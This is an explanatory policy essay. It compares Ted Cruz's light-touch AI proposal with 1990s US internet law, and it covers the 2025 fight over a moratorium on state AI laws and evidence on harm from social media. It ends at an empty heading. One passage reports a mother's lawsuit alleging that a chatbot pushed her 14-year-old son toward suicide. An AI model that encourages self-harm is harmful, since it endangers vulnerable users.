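# Ted Cruz's proposal to regulate AI as the United States regulated the early internet

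## What Washington did about the internet in the 1990s

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles about 37 percent of the Senate's bills on artificial intelligence (AI), by Kraus's count in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026). He proposes that the United States regulate AI with the "light touch" it used for the early internet, setting few rules in advance and acting mainly against specific harms after they appear. His plan would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations and limit the rules that states can impose on AI.

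Cruz's precedent is a series of decisions that Congress and President Bill Clinton made between 1996 and 1998. The main ones were a telecommunications law, a White House policy paper and a tax law, which did quite different things. In the same years, Washington also passed other laws and brought one very large lawsuit, all of which are hard to describe as a light touch.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

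President Clinton signed the *Telecommunications Act of 1996* on 8 February of that year. Its stated purpose was "to promote competition and reduce regulation", and most of its text concerns telephones, broadcasting and cable television. Cruz calls the Act a decision to deregulate, which is partly right.

Local telephone service was then a monopoly in most of the country, and Congress tried to open it to competition by imposing new duties on the established phone companies. Each had to connect rivals' networks to its own wherever technically possible, at the same quality it gave itself. It also had to rent out parts of its network separately, sell its services wholesale to resellers, and let rivals install equipment on its premises. If the companies could not agree on a price, the state's utility regulator could arbitrate and set one based on cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC),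 which oversees telephones and broadcasting, had six months to write the detailed rules. The Act also told the FCC to review its regulations every two years and let it stop applying those that competition had made unnecessary. The phone companies' new duties mattered to the internet because most households reached it by dialling in over a phone line.

### Section 230

The important part of the Act for online services is Section 230. In it, Congress wrote that these services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and made it national policy to keep their market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The section's operative provision protects the services against lawsuits.

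The law changed a rule that a New York court had applied shortly before in a libel case. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, posted on one of its bulletin boards that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. The court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy was responsible for the post, much as a newspaper is for a letter it prints, because Prodigy screened its boards for offensive messages. The ruling gave online services a reason not to screen posts at all.

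Under Section 230, the firm could still sue the person who wrote the post, if it could identify them. Its suit against Prodigy would fail, because courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else supplied. Prodigy would no longer risk liability by screening its boards, or by deleting the post in good faith. It would be protected even if it knew about the post and left it up. A federal appeals court settled that point in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), holding that the immunity covers a publisher's ordinary choices about whether to run, alter or withdraw material. Other courts widely adopted this reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). The firm would have a case against Prodigy only if Prodigy had written the libel or helped create it.

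Courts applied Section 230's shield well beyond libel, to claims of negligence and violations of state discrimination law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. Congress had exempted federal criminal law, intellectual property law and electronic communications privacy law, and later added some sex-trafficking claims to the exceptions. States could still enforce any law that did not conflict with the section. Because libel and negligence are mostly matters of state law, a shield against such suits also overrides state law. Cruz accuses large technology companies of using the section to silence Americans, and has proposed changes short of repeal.

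### The 1997 Framework

On 1 July 1997 the White House published "A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", its policy paper on doing business over the internet. The paper sets out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage industry to regulate itself wherever appropriate.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions. Buyers and sellers should make their own agreements, free of unnecessary new regulations, paperwork, taxes and tariffs.
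3. Where government does have to act, it should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. Governments should recognise what is unusual about the internet. They should not assume that sixty years of telephone, radio and television rules fit it, and they should revise or drop laws that get in its way.
5. The same legal principles should apply across state and national borders, whatever the location of the buyer or seller.

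The paper had no legal force of its own. Clinton put it into effect with a directive to the heads of executive departments and agencies, published as the *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997) in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents. Cruz has said that Clinton "signed into law an executive order", in remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published in *We Must Do Both*. The directive was a presidential memorandum. Calling it an executive order is a minor error, since presidents use both to instruct the executive branch, but calling it a law matters more because it instructed federal agencies and could not bind Congress, the states or any company.

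Clinton gave the agencies thirteen instructions, several with a twelve-month deadline. The U.S. Trade Representative was to seek international agreement not to charge tariffs on products delivered over the internet. The Commerce Department was to help make the domain name system private and competitive, and to encourage industry to develop privacy codes and filtering software for parents. The Treasury was to work with state and local governments on agreements to prevent new taxes that discriminated against internet commerce. One instruction pointed towards more law, because the Commerce Department was to seek ratification of two new copyright treaties and the administration was already drafting legislation to carry them out.

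The Framework's preference for self-regulation also came with conditions. The White House said government action was appropriate against consumer fraud. It preferred private efforts to protect privacy, but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if those efforts were ineffective. On data collected from children, it warned more bluntly that without prompt progress "government action may be required".

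### The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998

The memorandum could only ask the states to cooperate on taxes, but Congress could compel them, and did so fifteen months later with the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). The act barred states and local governments from taxing internet access, meaning the monthly bill from an internet provider, and from imposing "multiple" or "discriminatory" taxes on online sales. Taxes are "multiple" when, say, two states tax the same purchase and neither gives credit for what the other collected. A tax is "discriminatory" when it treats an online sale worse than an equivalent offline one. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, a state may not tax a book at a higher rate on a bookshop's website than at its counter.

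Congress left ordinary sales tax in place, along with older taxes on internet access in the thirteen states that already had them. An internet provider lost the tax protection if it did not offer new customers software for screening out material harmful to minors, and a commercial website lost it if it knowingly published such material without checking the age of its visitors. Congress also set up a commission of nineteen members, eight of them from state and local government, to study internet taxation and report within eighteen months.

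The ban on internet taxes was first enacted for three years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate text of October 1998, in the Congressional Record (1998), has it "ending 3 years after the date of the enactment". Congress then extended the ban eight times: in 2001 to November 2003, in 2004 to November 2007, in 2007 to November 2014, and by five shorter steps in 2014 and 2015, one of which lasted eleven days. It became permanent in February 2016. The longest fixed term was seven years, although Cruz told his committee in May 2025 that Congress had enacted a "10-year Internet tax moratorium", according to the transcript of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

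Congress had to reconsider the law at each renewal as the technology changed. Some states had begun taxing broadband over telephone lines, arguing that it was a telecommunications service and so outside the ban. In 2004 Congress extended the ban to those connections but let states tax telephone calls made over the internet. The states lost revenue, though the amount is hard to measure. One estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites puts the loss at up to $6.5 billion a year, on the generous assumption that every state and locality would otherwise have applied its sales tax to internet access.

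### What does not fit the phrase

The Defense Department paid for the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, from 1969, and the National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone until 1995. The White House conceded in 1997 that government had "played a role in financing the initial development of the Internet", though it credited the later expansion mainly to private companies. The private firms of the 1990s were therefore building on something the government had already paid for. This does not contradict what Cruz says about rules, since funding a network is different from regulating it.

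The indecency rules of 1996 are a more direct problem. Section 230 belongs to a part of the Telecommunications Act called the Communications Decency Act, which also made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send indecent material to a minor online or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. A website could defend itself by showing that it had taken effective steps to keep minors out, such as requiring a credit card or an adult access code. On 26 June 1997, five days before Clinton issued the Framework, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* as a violation of free speech. The ban on obscenity stood, and so did Section 230, which nobody had challenged in the case. The American internet grew up without broad federal rules on indecency largely because of the Court. Congress had voted for such rules, and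 it kept pursuing the same aim. The age checks that earned a website its tax protection in 1998 were largely the ones that had served as defences in 1996.

Two more laws from October 1998 put duties on internet companies, and Kraus cites both as evidence that early policy "was not uniformly laissez-faire". The Digital Millennium Copyright Act implemented the copyright treaties that Clinton had asked for. It banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and it protected online services from damages for their users' piracy if they met certain conditions. A hosting service, for example, must remove infringing material when the copyright owner gives notice. A website can therefore lose its protection by ignoring a complaint about a pirated song, whereas Section 230 protects it even if it ignores a complaint about a libellous post.

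The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites aimed at children under 13, and sites that know a user is that young, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. Congress passed it in the same omnibus bill as the Internet Tax Freedom Act, about sixteen months after the White House's warning about children's data. This sequence fits the Framework's own logic fairly well, because the government had asked for self-regulation, judged the result insufficient and then legislated.

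In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for using its monopoly in personal computer operating systems against Netscape, whose web browser threatened that monopoly. A trial judge ordered the company split in two. An appeals court threw out that order in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, and a settlement then restricted how the company could deal with computer makers and rival software firms. The government sued under an antitrust statute from 1890 and needed no new rule. The case therefore counts as light-touch regulation if that means acting against specific harms after they appear, although it was probably a heavy burden for Microsoft.

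### Three meanings of "light touch"

People who call Washington's approach to the internet in the 1990s a "light touch" may mean that it wrote no new federal rules, protected companies from liability, or limited what states could do.

| Measure | New federal rules? | Protection from liability? | Limits on state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act, telephone provisions | Yes, mainly for established phone companies | No | Yes: states may not shut out new phone companies |
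| Indecency rules (1996) | Yes, until the Supreme Court's ruling | Only for sites that kept minors out | Yes, on conflicting liability |
| Section 230 (1996) | No; it declared a policy against them | Yes, for what users post | Yes, on conflicting liability |
| The 1997 Framework | No; it told agencies to avoid unnecessary ones | No | No; it asked for cooperation |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | No, apart from conditions on filtering and age checks | No | Yes, on certain taxes |
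| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) | Yes | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Yes | No | Yes, on conflicting liability |
| Microsoft case (1998) | No; it applied existing law | No | No; states were among the plaintiffs |

Both the Framework and the opening of Section 230 stated a general policy against new federal rules for the internet, but Congress wrote such rules anyway. It passed the indecency rules in the same Act as Section 230, and it passed the copyright act and the children's privacy act within a year and a half after the Framework was released. Section 230's liability shield had far more force than either policy statement, but it protects a company only from responsibility for other people's words.

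Congress overrode state internet laws only on particular subjects, such as taxes on internet access or liability for users' posts, and otherwise left states free to make rules for internet companies. The White House wanted uniform rules for online contracts and urged all the states to adopt the same model legislation. The closest precedent for the ban on enforcing state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 is the internet tax moratorium, which began as a three-year pause and left state laws on subjects other than tax in force.

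## Cruz's argument in 2024 and 2025, and the evidence on American and European growth

In 2024 Cruz and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, published an op-ed titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". They attacked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. They opened by praising Clinton's internet policy, writing in a passage that Kraus quotes that its "hands-off approach" had "unleashed extraordinary economic growth and prosperity".

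Cruz gave a fuller version of his argument on 8 May 2025, when he chaired a hearing with four technology executives. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, he began by saying that Washington had deliberately chosen a light touch for the internet, while European countries chose "a series of heavy-handed regulations." He said the two economies were "virtually identical in size" in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed the difference almost entirely to technology and shale oil and gas. He concluded that Congress faces the same choice on AI, and that taking the European path would hand the lead to China.

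Some details of Cruz's account do not match the record. Besides describing a three-year tax moratorium as a ten-year one, he dated Washington's choice to "the early 1990s", although the laws he named are from 1996 and 1998. He counted Clinton's intellectual property treaties as part of the light-touch approach, although the copyright act that implemented two of them added rules. He also credited the policy with "hundreds of thousands of new jobs", whereas an earlier statement, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, gave the figure as "millions".

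His account of Europe has a larger problem. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee after he released his AI framework in September 2025, Cruz said that Europe had answered the early internet with a "prior approval regulatory approach". But the European Union's main internet law of that period, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, barred member states from requiring online services to get authorisation before starting up. It also protected hosting services from liability for their users' posts until they knew of illegal material, which made it stricter than Section 230 but similar to the American copyright law of 1998.

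### What the four executives said

Cruz asked his witnesses how harmful it would be for America to create a "prior approval" process for AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it would be "disastrous", and the other three broadly agreed. The four differed more on what the government should do instead, and only Altman and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, directly endorsed the internet precedent.

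Altman told the senators that he learned to program in an attic in St. Louis during the internet boom, and that he did not think the internet "could have happened anywhere else". He expected some rules and guardrails for AI, but wanted "an approach like the internet". He also thought it would be very hard to comply with fifty different sets of state rules. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said no, adding that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far.

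Altman had asked for much more two years earlier, in May 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new federal agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. Such a licence is a form of prior approval, even if it covers only the most capable systems, and OpenAI would have been among the first companies to need one. Altman did not mention the proposal in his answer to Cruz, but he told Schatz that he had become more afraid of overregulation as he "learned more about how the world works".

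Smith accepted Cruz's precedent but drew a different lesson from it. He said the United States never passed a national privacy law, while Europe passed two, and most American companies of any size now follow the European rules at home because running one system is cheaper. He told the committee that "you must do something" if the country wants to influence other countries' rules. He suggested starting from Cruz's "lightweight approach" and building support for it abroad.

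At the end of the hearing Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Smith said yes, and recalled Cruz's argument that this had "worked for the internet". But Smith wanted the federal government to use the time to lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". If the reviews were compulsory, they would be hard to distinguish from the prior approval he had just warned against. In 2023 Microsoft had also supported licensing for the most capable models.

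Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said almost nothing about the internet laws. In her prepared statement, she credited speed with turning American inventions into global industries, "from semiconductors to the internet", and asked for simple export rules and an "aligned Federal approach" with thoughtful regulation. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, worried mainly about rules that differ from place to place. If states defined the same activity differently, he wrote, companies might have to design separate products for each, and newer firms like his would suffer most. He added that a data centre could be "trapped" in a state whose rules kept its owner from using it fully. He had the same complaint about Europe, that each member country sets its own rules.

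Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set AI standards. Three of the four witnesses, Su, Intrator and Smith, said yes, and Altman said it was unnecessary but could help. Cruz later told the witnesses that "standards" is often a "code word for regulations".

### The supporters' reasons

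Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the American approach to the internet one of the "greatest public policy success stories of our lifetimes" in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*. In other testimony, published by the institute, he said that Congress and Clinton let digital technologies be "born free". A company could launch a product without first persuading a regulator that it was safe or useful, and the government dealt with problems as they arose. With this approach, nobody has to guess in advance which products will turn out well. Thierer adds that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American.

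Another argument concerns uncertainty. Will Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, contrasts Biden's order on AI with a passage in the 1997 Framework about why companies were slow to do business online. The White House wrote that they lacked a "predictable legal environment" and feared new regulations and taxes. The passage supports a promise not to regulate, which removes that fear, but it supports a clear law about as well, because companies can plan around a rule they know.

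Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues that Congress should preempt state AI laws "like they did internet taxes". It says that state legislators have introduced thousands of AI proposals and that no company could comply with fifty different regimes. Intrator's worry about stranded data centres is a concrete example of this problem. The tax act, though, overrode state law only on internet taxes.

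The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has objected to rules that fit AI badly. For example, lenders must tell people why they were refused credit, and Kraus reports that the Chamber wants this requirement relaxed because some AI models' decisions are hard to explain. The 1997 Framework made a similar point about applying telephone and broadcasting rules to the internet. But the credit rule exists so that applicants can find mistakes or challenge unfair decisions, which seems no less important when a model makes the decision.

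### How far has America pulled ahead?

Cruz's main figure is correct in dollars at market exchange rates. The table uses rounded World Bank figures and counts the EU's current 27 members in every year, so Britain's departure does not affect the comparison.

| | 1993 | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output (trillion dollars) | 6.9 | 14.8 | 29.2 |
| EU output (trillion dollars) | 6.7 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
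| US economy compared with the EU's | About equal | 9 percent smaller | 50 percent larger |
| US population (millions) | 260 | 304 | 340 |
| EU population (millions) | 423 | 439 | 450 |
| US output per head compared with the EU's | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |

The middle column doesn't fit Cruz's argument well. In 2008, ten years after Congress passed the last of the laws he praises, the European economy was larger than the American one. Much of Europe's lead came from the exchange rate. A euro bought about $1.47 in 2008 and about $1.08 in 2024, and a fall of that size reduces Europe's output in dollars by about a quarter even if Europeans produce as much as before.

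The American population also grew faster than the European one, which accounts for about half of the divergence in output. Between 1993 and 2024 the ratio of American to European output rose from about 1.02 to 1.50, a factor of 1.48. Over the same years the American population grew by 31 percent and the European one by 6 percent, which would have raised the ratio by a factor of 1.23 (1.31 divided by 1.06) with no change in output per head. Faster American growth in output per head accounts for the remaining factor of 1.20. The difference in population growth came from immigration and more births, and internet policy is unlikely to have caused much of it.

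Economists usually compare living standards at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, used this measure in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report requested by the European Commission. He put the gap between American and European total output at 12 percent in 2023. The gap in output per head was 34 percent, but it had already been 31 percent in 2002. Americans were well ahead of Europeans before most of today's large internet companies existed, and by this measure their lead has grown slowly.

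Draghi's report does support Cruz on the importance of technology. It attributes about 70 percent of the gap in output per head between Europe and the United States to lower European productivity, and finds that, outside the main computing and communications industries, European productivity kept roughly level with American productivity from 2000 to 2019. Cruz is also right that cheap shale energy has helped American industry, since European companies pay several times as much for natural gas. But that part of the growth has nothing to do with how Washington treated the internet, so it weakens the 50 percent figure as evidence for a light touch.

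### Did regulation cause the gap?

Cruz told the hearing that by 2000 the United States had seen five straight years of "historic highs" in productivity gains and investment growth. Productivity growth did speed up in those years, although it had been about as fast for much of the period from the late 1940s to the early 1970s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much different kinds of equipment, labour and efficiency contributed to growth. Productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and they attributed about two thirds of the rise to information technology. Businesses were buying more computers, software and communications equipment, and manufacturers were getting better at making computers and chips.

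This fits Cruz's view that technology drove the boom, but it does not show that internet policy caused the advances in technology. The acceleration had begun before Clinton issued the Framework in July 1997, and none of the laws Cruz cites dealt with making chips or computers. A welcoming policy may still have encouraged companies to invest in going online. Oliner and Sichel's method cannot separate that effect from the fall in computer prices.

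Cruz's evidence on AI was that EU firms receive 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of the American amount. He attributed the figure to "one EU Commission report" that "directly blames" European regulation. He did not name the report, but Draghi's has the same numbers: 61 percent for American companies, 17 percent for Chinese ones and 6 percent for those in the EU. Draghi severely criticises European regulation, counting around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Cruz presented regulation as the only cause, but Draghi also blames a shortage of risk capital, an incomplete single market and the difficulty of turning university research into companies.

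Studies of particular European rules offer better evidence for Cruz. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), the economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker examined the EU's 2002 privacy directive, which limited how websites could track their visitors. They used surveys of 3.3 million people covering 9,596 advertising campaigns. Within each campaign, chance determined who saw the advertisement, so they could measure how well it worked by comparing the stated intention to buy of people who had seen it with that of people who had not. After the directive took effect, the difference between the two groups fell by about 65 percent in Europe relative to other countries. Advertising funded Google and Facebook, so a rule that made it less effective could plausibly have held back European rivals.

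Three later studies concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's broad privacy law, which took effect in May 2018:

- Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American trend, European start-ups made 17.6 percent fewer deals a week, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller.
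- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half.
- Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop the small ones, which raised concentration in that market by 17 percent.

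The last result is relevant to Cruz's claim that European rules leave room only for large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists", because the suppliers that gained share mostly belonged to Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. The venture capital study covers only the first months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. App stores are global, so the app study has no unaffected group for comparison, and some of the apps may have disappeared for other reasons. None of these studies measures the value of the privacy that Europeans gained. Still, they use different data and reach similar conclusions, which makes it hard to argue that the rules did no economic harm.

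They are a much weaker explanation of why America has the technology giants. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and both dominated their markets long before 2018. Kraus objects to Cruz's argument on these grounds, writing that most of the EU's major technology rules arrived after American companies were already dominant and so "cannot fully account" for the gap. The exceptions are the 2002 directive and a 1995 data protection directive, which came early enough to matter. Goldfarb and Tucker's results suggest how, but these directives mainly concern businesses that use personal data, so they do not obviously explain why Europe produced no equivalent of Amazon's shop or Apple's phone.

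Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a different explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). European start-ups have less access to venture capital and depend more on banks, which are reluctant to lend to young companies with few assets. According to Draghi, the EU raises 5 percent of the world's venture capital and the United States 52 percent. Bankruptcy law in parts of Europe also punishes founders for longer after a failure, which makes starting a risky company less attractive. A European company expanding across borders faces new languages and national laws, while an American one starts with a huge home market. Finally, Bradford argues, the United States has been better at attracting talented immigrants.

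Smith made a very similar point at Cruz's hearing. Asked about America's advantages over China, he said the greatest over fifty years of digital technology had been its ability to attract talented people from abroad and find investors for their companies. The regulatory delay he described in most detail was also unrelated to AI rules. He said Microsoft could usually get state and local permits for a data centre in six to nine months, but the federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months.

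Bradford compares institutions but does not estimate how much each one contributed, so regulation could also be a cause. Her point about divided markets also supports part of Cruz's proposal. If national differences hold back European companies, fifty state AI laws could do the same to American ones. Kraus thinks this argument is stronger than Cruz's case against EU-wide rules. But it supports having one set of rules, whether light or heavy. The EU wrote the GDPR partly to replace differing national privacy laws, so the law could make it easier for companies to operate across borders while also raising their overall costs.

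Evidence on AI itself is still limited. Altman told the hearing that OpenAI often launches new features later in the EU because of the "long process before a model can go out". The delays disadvantage European users, but they are weak evidence about whether Europeans can build AI companies of their own. A 2025 survey that Kraus cites asked small technology businesses whether government regulation had delayed their AI products. Among developers in Europe, 59 percent said it had, compared with 44 percent in the United States, where Congress had passed no general AI law. A trade association commissioned the survey, and the companies themselves judged whether regulation had delayed them. Even if their answers are accurate, the difference of 15 percentage points is small compared with the tenfold difference in funding.

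## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and the objection from social media

Congress took up the idea of limiting state AI laws within weeks of Cruz's May 2025 hearing. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republicans' tax and spending package. One provision would have barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI. It covered both existing and new laws, and it put no federal rules in their place.

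Republicans were using reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills, and Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, promised to use it to challenge the moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reports that the text Cruz's committee released on 5 June would have required states to observe the ten-year moratorium if they took money from the federal programme for extending broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach on 21 June, CFO Dive reported.

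Senators then argued over how much money was at stake. A revised text of 25 June applied the moratorium to states that chose to take part of a new $500 million fund for AI. Cruz's committee called this "voluntary and not a federal mandate", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. Cantwell said the wording still endangered the $42.45 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband. Split evenly among fifty states, the new fund comes to $10 million per state and the broadband money to about $850 million. Many states could have turned down $10 million to keep their AI laws, but they could hardly have turned down $850 million.

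Cruz had already cited the internet tax moratorium of 1998 on 8 May, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress had passed it so that state laws would not "balkanize and stymie the promise of e-commerce". He promised a bill of his own to "prevent needless state overregulation". He wrongly gave the tax moratorium's length as ten years, the same as the proposed AI ban. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, objected that the tax act dealt with one "well-defined activity, taxation". Opponents expected the AI ban to cover state laws on hiring software, medical decisions and political deepfakes. Cruz's Senate version was milder than the 1998 act in one way, because a state could avoid the ban by refusing the money.

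By the end of June, Cruz was relying on Clinton's policy more generally. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that America's choice of a light touch "was critical and benefited America massively", and that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would hand China a "massive gift".

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the opposition within Cruz's party. She wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which restricts using AI to copy a musician's voice or likeness without permission. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years. They also agreed to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

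The proviso undid much of the exemption. The ELVIS Act probably burdens AI companies disproportionately because it falls almost entirely on them, as the Institute for Law and AI argued in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) saw the same problem with many child-safety laws, which legislators had written specifically to address algorithms.

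Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June, citing "problems with the language", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz voted to remove it and that only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. President Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

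Cruz had given up by the time of the vote, so the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. Blackburn had earlier proposed a two-year pause. After the vote, Blackburn (2025) wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* that states had every right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation". She objected to removing state laws with nothing to replace them.

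### The argument from social media

Opponents objected to the moratorium for several reasons, including states' rights and the broadband money. Some also responded to Cruz's argument from history by saying that Washington had taken the same light-touch approach to social media and that it had gone badly.

In a speech on 3 June, Markey called the ban "a recipe to repeat the failures from the last decade". The Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) mistakenly prints the speech under Senator Jeff Merkley's name. Markey blamed the failure to regulate large technology companies for a privacy crisis and a mental health crisis among teenagers. Some Republicans shared the worry. At Cruz's hearing in May, Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, and Altman answered "not particularly". Moreno said he did not want to overregulate,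 but that Congress could not repeat the mistakes of an era "where children got harmed".

Critics also argued that Congress had failed to respond. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn told the Senate on the morning of the vote, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The Kids Online Safety Act, which she leads with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, could have been one of her examples. It would give social media companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it, according to Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media*. Blackburn was still asking Congress to pass it in May 2026, in *Big Tech Won't Protect Our Kids. Congress Must*.

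By Blackburn's count, more than two dozen states had enacted AI safeguards in the year before the vote. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, wrote to Congress against the ban. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, feared it would weaken his ability to deal with unforeseen harms from AI. The Kids Code Coalition, a child-safety group, said that states had been "the first line of response" to technology's effects on children. If Congress left AI alone, as it had social media, and also stopped the states from acting, no legislature would be left to respond.

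Altman had told the May hearing that AI is "quite different than social media", because people use it one on one, and that it is "a little bit dangerous" to discuss the two in the same way. But private conversation has its own dangers. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter quoted in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, she wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Altman himself said at the hearing that people's reliance on AI for emotional support needed to be watched carefully.

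A legal difference also supports Altman's point. Section 230 protects companies only from lawsuits over what other people write. Because a chatbot writes its own replies, AI companies may start with less protection than social media companies had.

### How much harm did social media do?

Some of the best evidence comes from Facebook's opening to American colleges, one after another, between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges still waiting for it, which removes trends common to both. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that other researchers have found for losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health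 was hurting their studies.

Experiments on adults give similar figures. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who stayed on. They gained about an hour a day but knew less about the news.

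Allcott and other colleagues reported two larger trials, with about 35,000 people between them, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). Six weeks off Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations compared with one week off, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

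These trials may miss part of the effect, because someone who leaves Instagram still lives among people who use it. They also provide little evidence about children, who were the senators' main concern. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health "at the population level". The committee still thought that social media was harming some young people, and recommended standards for how companies design their products.

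Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link with Mental Health* (2024) and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objects that such averages mix breaks from social media of a few days, which may cause something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which seem to help.

On this evidence, social media probably makes its users slightly unhappier on average, but this falls well short of showing that it caused the teenage mental health crisis Markey described. A few people can still be seriously harmed when the average effect is small, and a Los Angeles jury considered this kind of individual harm in March 2026.

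### What the courts decided

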